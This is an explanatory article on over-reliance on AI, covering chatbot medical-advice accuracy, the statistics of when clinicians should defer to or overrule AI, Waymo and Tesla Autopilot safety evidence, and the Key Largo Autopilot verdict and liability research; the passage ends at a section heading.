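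| How the models received the case and answered | Advice not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a letter | 17% |
| A patient's wording, with a letter | 21% |
| A patient's wording, in free text | 50% |

Every free-text answer in the last row that was not urgent enough still told the patient to get care the same day. A few hours' delay could be fatal in an asthma attack, but that advice is much safer than telling the patient to wait a week. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

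Models may more often err by recommending more urgent care than the patient needs. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, 88 per cent of the models' errors were of this kind. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers were right every time for both emergencies, but only 13.4 per cent of the time for problems that people could treat at home. Someone who follows overly urgent advice loses time and perhaps money, and takes up an appointment, but is seldom physically harmed.

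### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

Few cases have been documented, but that is weak evidence of how many people have been harmed. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day. If wrong advice seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would be 40 people a day, or more than 14,000 a year. Nobody knows the true rate, and records would miss most such cases.

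**Doctors often don't know that a patient used AI.** In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 66.3 per cent of the 383 people who answered the question had not told their doctor or other health professional that they used it. The man with bromide poisoning at first told staff he took no medicines or supplements, and mentioned ChatGPT only as he recovered. Hospitals may not record their own staff's use either. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, urges them to document when AI contributes to a diagnosis.

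**Reporting systems aren't designed to track harm from unchecked AI outputs.** The FDA's device reports can show that a product was in use when a patient was injured, but they are not meant to establish what caused the injury or whether a clinician checked the output. Reuters found 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice at home would not normally appear in these records.

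**Staff may not report harm.** ECRI attributes underreporting to complicated reporting systems and workplaces where people fear the consequences of speaking up, according to TechTarget (2026). A doctor who accepted a wrong AI suggestion would have to report her own mistake as well as the software's.

**It is often hard to tell whether the software caused the harm.** When the software and the radiologist both miss a patient's cancer, the radiologist might have missed it without the software too, and medical records seldom show what the radiologist would have decided alone.

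Records can also overstate harm. According to at least 16 FDA reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic, which is not a neutral judge, reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed one such event and that no patient had been harmed. Databases compiled from news stories can be even less reliable. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Misdiagnosis Leads to Patient Harm in China*, describes hospital admissions and worsened illnesses, but according to its AI-generated explanation, no actual harm was reported.

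### Why did ECRI rank AI first?

In March 2026, ECRI put the "AI diagnostic dilemma" at the top of its ten patient-safety concerns for the year. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* explains that AI can give wrong answers that appear authoritative, and that clinicians who depend on it too much may lose some of their ability to think critically. It also lists automation bias as a danger.

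The ranking is a judgement by experts at ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, based on research and incident reports. They used five criteria: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how many patients it would affect, how hard the problem is to recognise or address, and how much pressure it would put on an organisation (Advisory Board, 2026).

A problem can therefore rank highly because it is hard to detect, even if few injuries are on record. The ranking is a reasonable warning to hospitals that are adopting these tools quickly, but it does not show that AI harms more patients than poor access to rural healthcare, which came second. "Lack of Recognition and Reporting of Harm Events" came fifth on ECRI's list, and that problem also limits what the experts could know about AI.

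ECRI also publishes a separate list of health technology hazards, and chatbot misuse ranked first for 2026. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that the list covers the hazards ECRI considers most urgent, not necessarily those that cause the most frequent or severe incidents.

### How does this compare with ordinary care, or none?

Patients are also harmed when nobody uses AI. The clinicians who read knee MRI scans made far more mistakes without the software than with it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that compared real care with and without an LLM's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 94 of 4,654 patients whose clinicians worked without the LLM and 102 of 4,693 whose clinicians had it, a difference that could be due to chance.

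Reviewers of the Kenyan trial attributed no serious harm to the LLM. That is reassuring about common dangers, but with about 4,700 patients in the LLM group, the trial could easily have missed a harm that affects one patient in 5,000. Two weeks is also too short for most missed cancers to be discovered.

For people at home, the alternative to a chatbot may be a web search, a long wait for an appointment or no advice at all. More than 60 per cent of US areas short of primary care, dental or mental health professionals are rural, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*, and poor access can delay care and lead to more deaths. A chatbot could save the life of someone in such an area by telling them to go to hospital, but this would not appear in incident reports.

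But false reassurance could also do the most damage where care is hard to get. *Solidarity or Segregation* warns that people there may come to treat a persuasive, sympathetic chatbot as an adequate substitute for a trained professional. They would also find it hardest to check its advice with a doctor.

Chatbots already influence whether people seek medical care. In the Saudi survey, 22.3 per cent of participants said they had postponed seeing a doctor because AI reassured them, and 25.3 per cent said they had sought care because AI recommended it. The survey did not establish how many in either group chose correctly. Staying at home on a chatbot's advice can be fatal for someone with a blood clot, though it saves someone with a cold a trip.

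In the fairest comparison so far, a trial by Bean and colleagues, people with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as people without one. All participants could look things up, however, so the trial cannot show how using a chatbot compares with having no advice.

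## When is it better to follow the AI than to overrule it?

Overruling an AI system improves results only if the person corrects more errors than she introduces. That is hard when the system is right far more often than she is. In several medical experiments, an AI working alone scored higher than doctors using it. Waymo's own studies also found that its driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. But a system with a good average may still be much less accurate for some patients or on some roads.

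### The case for deferring

Suppose software and a doctor both judge whether scans show a fracture. The software is right on 95 scans in 100, the doctor is right on 85, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 scans, they disagree on about 185. The software is right on about 142 of those and the doctor on about 43. Unless she can see something in a particular scan that shows which of them is right, she should go with the software. If she always kept to her own reading, she would make 100 more mistakes than if she always followed the software.

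Patients also come to harm when doctors reject good advice from an AI. The clinicians who read knee MRI scans, for example, made far fewer mistakes with AI than on their own. Harm from rejecting good advice is easy to overlook. When a doctor dismisses a correct warning, the result looks like an ordinary human error, and few people would attribute it to how she used AI.

### How good must a person be at overruling?

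Three numbers determine how often a person and a system are right together:

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

Here a is the system's accuracy, f is the share of its right answers that the person overrules, and g is the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. The table shows 1,000 cases in which the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the person corrects 40 per cent of its errors.

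| | She overrules 5% of right answers | She overrules 2% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she keeps | 855 | 882 |
| Wrong answers she corrects | 40 | 40 |
| Joint accuracy | 89.5% | 92.2% |

If she wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the system's right answers, she spoils 45 of them and corrects 40 wrong ones, so the system would do better without her. At 2 per cent, she spoils only 18, so she and the system together do better than the system alone. She breaks even when f = g(1 − a) ÷ a, where f is the share of right answers she spoils, g is the share of wrong answers she corrects, and a is the system's accuracy. Here, that is about 4.4 per cent.

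A more accurate system leaves less room for mistaken overruling. If she still corrects 40 per cent of its errors, the break-even points are:

| System's accuracy | Share of right answers she can overrule before the pair does worse than the system |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

With the 99 per cent system, she can wrongly overrule only about one right answer in 250 before she would do better to follow it every time. Few people are likely to be that selective, especially while also catching two errors in five.

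A person using an AI system may be less accurate than the system alone but still much more accurate than the person alone. A doctor who would be right 80 per cent of the time on her own benefits from using the system even if she overrules it too often and is right only 89.5 per cent of the time.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose each of the 45 spoiled answers sends a healthy patient for an unnecessary second scan, while each of the 40 corrections finds a cancer. Overruling the AI then lowers accuracy by half a percentage point but leaves the patients better off.

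### Do doctors make good use of better advice?

In a trial from late 2023, doctors gained little from using an AI that outscored them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual sources. Scorers who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked the answers on the same points as in Qazi and colleagues' trial with planted errors.

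The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors would probably have scored much higher if they had handed in its answers unchanged.

The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-4's advantage, because the researchers had refined the prompt they used when it worked alone. Of the 25 doctors with access to it, 16 had used it less than once a month or never. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but Sánchez notes that the trial did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models can do. It is still good evidence that people can have access to a better adviser and benefit little from it.

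Doctors gained far more from using an LLM in a later trial in Pakistan, which researchers at the Lahore university LUMS reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, published in *Nature Health*. All 58 doctors who completed the trial had been trained in using AI. Those who could consult an LLM scored 71.4 per cent on average, compared with 42.6 per cent for those with only conventional resources. Both groups had the training, so the trial cannot show how much it contributed. The unassisted doctors also scored far lower than those in the US trial, which left more room for improvement.

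GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it. But LUMS reports that doctors outperformed it in 31 per cent of cases, which involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed. A doctor who could recognise those cases and defer to the AI in the others would do better than either the AI alone or the doctors who used it.

Two further studies found that advice from GPT-4 helped. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 doctors a video of an actor describing chest pain. The doctors answered four questions and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's advice. Average accuracy rose from 47 to 65 per cent among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black woman.

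Only 12 per cent of the doctors had at first answered the most urgent question correctly, by choosing to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. However, the study used a single case and had no comparison group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without AI advice. GPT-4 also received a written description of a subtle sign on the heart tracing that the doctors had to spot for themselves.

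The other study, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further tests. Those with GPT-4 did better than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

### When do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

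In one of the experiments, people sorting pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they managed only 69 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI is wrong, which in the formula means a higher g and a lower f.

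The pooled experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so cases like the hotel reviews are probably more common now. Results also varied widely around the averages, and human-AI combinations did better at creating content, such as text, than at making decisions.

### How far ahead of doctors is AI?

On some difficult cases, the best systems now far outperform general doctors working alone. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and the doctors started with a short description of a patient and decided what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis.

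| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The figure in the headline *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) comes from comparing the tool on hard cases with doctors who had no reference materials and were right 22 per cent of the time. Doctors with textbooks and online sources were right 36 per cent of the time, so the tool was about 2.3 times as accurate as they were.

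In an earlier version, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), one model played a panel of five doctors. One doctor had to argue against the leading diagnosis, and another opposed expensive tests that would reveal little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A model without the panel treated an antibiotic as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel's questions covered hand sanitiser before it ordered any tests, and it got the diagnosis right.

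A second model held the case file and released only what the doctor or system asked for. If either ordered a test that the real patient never had, the model generated a plausible result. This allows a fair comparison, but real patients forget things, contradict themselves and may not be able to have the test that week.

None of the patients in the earlier study was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The emergency cases in the *Science* study are more typical, but the hospital had admitted these patients, so probably few had minor complaints. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors, not with the teams of specialists who would normally handle the hardest cases.

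The study therefore gives good evidence about the system's accuracy (a) on cases like these, but none about f or g, because no doctor saw the system's answer and decided whether to accept it. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use the system while doctors assess them independently.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest when an AI's lead is greatest. In one, summarised by epocrates, Brodeur and colleagues tested an LLM on 76 emergency department cases. At the first assessment, it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with 50.0 to 55.3 per cent for doctors, and its lead was largest when the least information was available. In the other, reported in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), Rao and colleagues found that LLMs were good at reaching a final diagnosis but worse at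 listing possible diagnoses.

Both findings can be true, because an AI may do worse when it has little information while doctors do even worse. The choice of whom to follow should depend on how the two compare on the same case, so a weak answer from the AI may still be the best one available.

### What happens when nobody supervises?

A driverless taxi has no driver to overrule it, so f and g in the formula are both zero, and the result depends only on how well the car drives.

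Waymo's own staff produced the best-known comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and estimates how often people driving in the same cities would have crashed over that distance. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

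Insurance claims show a similar result. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) reports two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo carried out the study with the insurer Swiss Re and benefits from good results, but other people file the claims, which makes them harder to undercount.

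Neither study covers enough miles to compare deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving would result in fewer than one death on average. The results also apply only to the places and conditions where Waymo operates, and they do not justify looking away from the road in a Level 2 car.

Removing the supervisor rules out lapses like the one in San Antonio. But then nobody in the car can catch the car's mistakes, so it has to be safe enough on its own.

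Driverless taxis still depend on remote staff. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at a dark signal, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays.

### When is the average a poor guide?

A system's overall accuracy can hide large differences between its answers. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, give the example of software that detects 95 per cent of pneumonia cases on chest X-rays and correctly clears 90 per cent of people without pneumonia. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the results are:

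| | Has pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share of these results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reports pneumonia | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Software reports no pneumonia | 5 | 810 | 99.4% |

The software is right about 90.5 per cent of patients overall, but only about half of those it flags have pneumonia. A doctor has good reason to accept the result when the software doesn't flag a patient, and to look closely when it does. If she applied the 90.5 per cent figure to every result, she would trust the flags far too much.

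The software may also do worse with patients unlike those it learned from. Toma and Yusupov note that software trained on patients of mixed ages can fail badly on children's wrists, which still have growth plates. Other systems have learned to recognise features of a particular hospital instead of signs of disease, and have been less accurate at other hospitals.

Statistics about a population cannot give a doctor certainty about one patient, but neither can her own judgement. She still has to choose, and the statistics are a sensible starting point unless she knows something that makes this patient different.

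Such knowledge is the best reason to overrule a system. The nurse in Nevada could see that a woman with a dialysis catheter might not tolerate a large amount of fluid, even if the software was better at detecting sepsis. The doctor in the morphine example could see that the girl did not weigh 44 kilograms. Long experience, or a general dislike of computers, is a much weaker reason if the system has a better record on similar cases.

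An AI's track record can go out of date. When Goh and colleagues put their chest-pain case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. A doctor who had learned to trust its original advice would have had no warning of the change.

### What if everyone follows the same system?

If many people follow one system, they all make its mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss one cancer in ten, and their misses are unrelated. Both will miss only one cancer in 100, so a second opinion catches most of what the first one missed. If both accept the same software's answer, and it also misses one in ten, the second opinion catches nothing that the first one missed. In practice, a second doctor's own judgment helps less than this example suggests, because some cancers are hard for every doctor to see.

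A mistake can be easier to correct when every car runs the same software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. Any car with that software could make the same error, but an update could reach the whole fleet, while thousands of human drivers with the same bad habit would each have to change it separately.

The case for deference is also weaker over the long run than for a single decision. Someone who always follows a system corrects none of its errors, and deskilling may leave her less able to correct them if the system gets worse. A hospital whose doctors always accept the AI's answer also stops collecting independent diagnoses to compare with it. If an update made the system less accurate, the hospital might not find out until patients were harmed.

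## Who is responsible when someone trusted a machine that was wrong?

Blame can fall on the person who trusted the machine, on its maker, or on the employer or regulator who left that person in charge of it, and often more than one of them is at fault. In the best-known case, a Florida jury put about two-thirds of the blame for a death on a driver who had stopped watching the road and one-third on Tesla. In medicine, experiments with mock jurors suggest that doctors take a greater legal risk when they overrule an AI than when they agree with it.

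### Three views of who is to blame

Carmakers usually hold the driver responsible. He agreed to supervise the system, the car and its manual told him how, and nobody else could look up and brake. In a court motion, Tesla (2025) argued that manufacturers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Blaming users should also give them a reason to check. The clerk with the invoices would probably check more of them if she had to pay for the mistakes. The evidence for this is mixed. In Mosier and colleagues' study, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference.

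Those who blame the maker reply that inattention is predictable. A carmaker knows that some drivers will pick up a phone once the car steers itself, just as a ladder manufacturer knows that some people will stand on the top step. Lawyers call this foreseeable misuse. A maker can also change the design of every car it sells, while a warning depends on each driver heeding it. On this view, a company cannot excuse itself by citing a warning in the manual if its advertising or weak monitoring encouraged people to trust the system too much.

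Others hold whoever assigned the task responsible. Bainbridge argued that nobody can follow a computer's decisions as it makes them, and a manager can make checking them even harder. Suppose a hospital buys software that marks tumours, then raises each radiologist's quota from 50 scans a day to 80. A radiologist now has less time to check each scan, and punishing her for missing a tumour will not give her more time. A regulator can be similarly at fault if it allows a product that is safe only when people watch it for hours with nothing to do.

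A court that awards damages often has to divide the fault into shares that add up to 100 per cent, but moral blame does not have to be divided this way. A driver who reads messages at 70 mph is just as careless even if the carmaker was careless too.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame when a technology fails, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it.

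One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then handed them control during an emergency.

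After the Tempe and Philadelphia crashes, prosecutors charged the person at the wheel and not the company, although the NTSB had also criticised Uber and Ford. This looks like a crumple zone, but critics can object that the idea excuses carelessness. The Tempe operator was looking at her phone when she could have been watching the road, so she had more control than the term suggests.

The second condition for over-reliance, that the person could have noticed the error, helps to separate people who are crumple zones from people who share the fault. A nurse who has three seconds to judge an alarm she cannot inspect is a crumple zone if her hospital blames her for getting it wrong. A driver who fails to brake with a clear road and ten seconds to react is at least partly at fault, but that does not excuse a company that knew many drivers would also fail to brake.

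### The crash at Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept to 45 mph on a road like this, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62. He dropped his phone during a call and reached down to find it.

The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee drove straight across and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

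The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the pretrial evidence. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking.

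The crash meets the four conditions for harm from over-reliance. The car did not respond to the junction or the Tahoe, McGee had time to see both, he was not looking, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. He had overridden the cruise control, as the driver in Katy apparently did, but he pressed the accelerator no more than a fifth of the way down and left the steering to Autopilot.

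His beliefs about the car are less clear. He testified that he knew it would not stop for stop signs but expected it to stop for a parked car. No one could establish what he would have done without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without it, and Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, accepted that it would be speculative to say he would have left his phone alone.

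Each side could use McGee's record with the car. In the three months he had owned it, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. After a lockout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the night of the crash, Autopilot had already locked him out once and given him five audible warnings.

The record shows that McGee had ample warning and ignored it. It also shows that Tesla's safeguard was easy to get around, and that the company had data on his misuse but did not retrain him and did little to restrict his use. The lockouts make McGee's conduct look worse, but they also weaken Tesla's argument that it had done enough.

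### What did the jury decide?

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They had already settled with McGee, so he was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. The jury considered whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings. Both were strict liability claims, which require a plaintiff to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

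According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three things:

- a way to keep Autopilot off roads it was not designed for
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Tesla's own manual supported the first complaint. In it, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and other roads with limited access, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road.

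The case also involved Tesla's marketing. In a video, Tesla had said that the person in the driver's seat "is not doing anything". According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, NHTSA found that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. But the pre-trial record contained no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he did not think statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had influenced his decision to buy the car. The marketing is therefore better evidence of how Tesla presented Autopilot than of why McGee looked down.

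In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It also awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

| | Total damages | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **About $329 million** | **$242.6 million** |

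More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is therefore punishment. Its share of the compensation comes to about $43 million.

The plaintiffs could collect because they were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver. In most US states, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault would get nothing from Tesla. If McGee had been the only person hurt at Key Largo, he would probably have received nothing, even if the jury had found the same defects and shares of fault. Lawsuits may therefore put less pressure on carmakers than the number of crashes suggests.

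### The appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. In February 2026 she refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

#### Was the car defective?

Tesla's main argument is that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee was pressing the accelerator. This is a strong reply to the complaint about automatic braking. The Chamber of Commerce adds that a car which braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for phantom threats, and another car could hit it from behind. Ford gave much the same reason for limiting its cruise control.

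The Chamber's reply is weaker on the other two features, monitoring the driver and limiting where the system works. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017, which used a camera to watch the driver and worked only on mapped highways. After its first investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads and get better at detecting inattention, but Tesla did not respond. These features were not standard in 2019, as the Chamber says, but a jury could reasonably find that Tesla knew about them and had good reason to adopt them.

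Causation is harder for the plaintiffs to prove. If Autopilot had refused to work on Card Sound Road, McGee might have watched the road because he had to steer, or he might have reached for the phone anyway. His 23 Autopilot lockouts support either possibility.

Tesla and its supporters also warn that large awards will make companies hold back features that save lives. The threat of a lawsuit could delay a useful feature, but it could also lead a company to add a driver camera. The argument is more convincing for automatic emergency braking, which has a good record of preventing crashes, than for automatic steering, which does not yet have one.

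#### Was the trial fair?

Tesla says the jurors heard too much about Musk's predictions, other accidents and the handling of data from McGee's car. In its August 2025 motion, Tesla noted that the court had already rejected a claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Two months later, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The sanction makes it harder for Tesla to dismiss its handling of the data as irrelevant, though the missing data do not by themselves mean that the car was defective.

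#### Did Tesla deserve punishment?

The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the award. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that Florida reserves such damages for conduct close to manslaughter. It says Tesla's conduct doesn't qualify because the company met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, and was less at fault than the driver. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla over another Autopilot crash.

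Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million. Tesla wants them to be no more than its share of the compensation, or about $43 million if the compensation stays the same.

The plaintiffs' lawyers accept that McGee shares the blame. One of them, Brett Schreiber, said the crash resulted from Tesla's "reckless and unsafe deployment of its system", according to CBT News. Another, Adam Boumel, said that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with no ruling since the supporting briefs of July 2026.

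The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, and few other cases have reached a verdict. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a settlement over a 2023 death that had led to a defect investigation. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla also settled a suit over a car that hit a parked fire truck while Autopilot was on, so no jury will consider what Musk had said in promoting the system. A settlement may compensate a family sooner, but it leaves no public finding about who was at fault.

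### Do jurors blame doctors who overrule the AI?

A doctor can be at fault for trusting an AI that was wrong or for dismissing one that was right. Jurors seem to punish doctors heavily for dismissing a correct AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this with mock jurors, because most real malpractice cases settle out of court or take years.

In their first experiment, people judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. They were more likely to hold him liable when an AI had flagged the scan as abnormal than when the AI had missed the bleeding too. They blamed him less if they knew how often the AI made mistakes. That makes sense, because a flag is weak evidence if half of all flags are false, as with the pneumonia software in Toma and Yusupov's example. A juror who does not know the error rate may assume the radiologist ignored a nearly certain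 warning.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes the second experiment, which used the same hypothetical case to test whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In that case, a 50-year-old came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and had a brain scan. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

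The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the result and then again with it.

| | Jurors | Found that the radiologist breached his duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's result | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| Two readings, before and after the AI's result | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

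In both versions, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. The difference between the jurors' verdicts is too large to put down to chance, but Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* slightly overstates it in saying that jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read the images once, since the figures give about 41 per cent.

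Jurors may have seen the second reading as extra care, or they may have been impressed that the radiologist formed his own opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the radiologist who read twice did both. It also has the usual limits of a mock trial, since participants read a short description alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Even when the radiologist read twice, more than half of the participants found a breach.

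#### The pressure to defer

These results give doctors a selfish reason to agree with the AI. If a radiologist accepts a negative result and misses a bleed, she can say that the software missed it too. If she overrules a flag and is wrong, the patient's lawyer has a record that the software caught the bleed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the cost of disagreeing is "too high".

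For every 1,000 patients, a doctor who accepted all the pneumonia software's flags to protect herself legally would send 90 people for treatment or further tests they did not need. She would also catch 95 real cases, so deferring to the software can benefit patients as well as protect her. But the fear of a lawsuit pushes her towards the software's answer even when she has good reason to think it is wrong.

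Telling jurors the software's error rate would relieve some of the pressure on doctors without excusing careless ones. Hospitals could prepare for this by recording how often their software is wrong on their own patients. Reading every scan twice would take far more of a radiologist's time.

### Can a clinician guarantee that the AI is safe?

Regulators often rely on a clinician to review an AI's output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, May 2026) that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot depend on it as a failsafe.

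In one example, a hormone specialist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to write down her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may face a lawsuit if the lump turns out to be cancer. Accepting the flag takes less work and exposes her to less legal risk, even if she still thinks the lump is harmless.

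The US drug regulator, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes busy clinicians can reliably catch the software's mistakes while treating patients, even though they can't see how it works. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, which supports this objection.

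That is a good argument against making clinicians the only safeguard, but not against having them check. The nurse in Nevada noticed a dialysis catheter that mattered to the treatment, which a developer in another city could not have done. The developer can test the software on thousands of patients and find a pattern of errors that no single doctor would see. It makes sense to hold each of them responsible for the errors they can find.

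### Should the law protect doctors from AI's mistakes?

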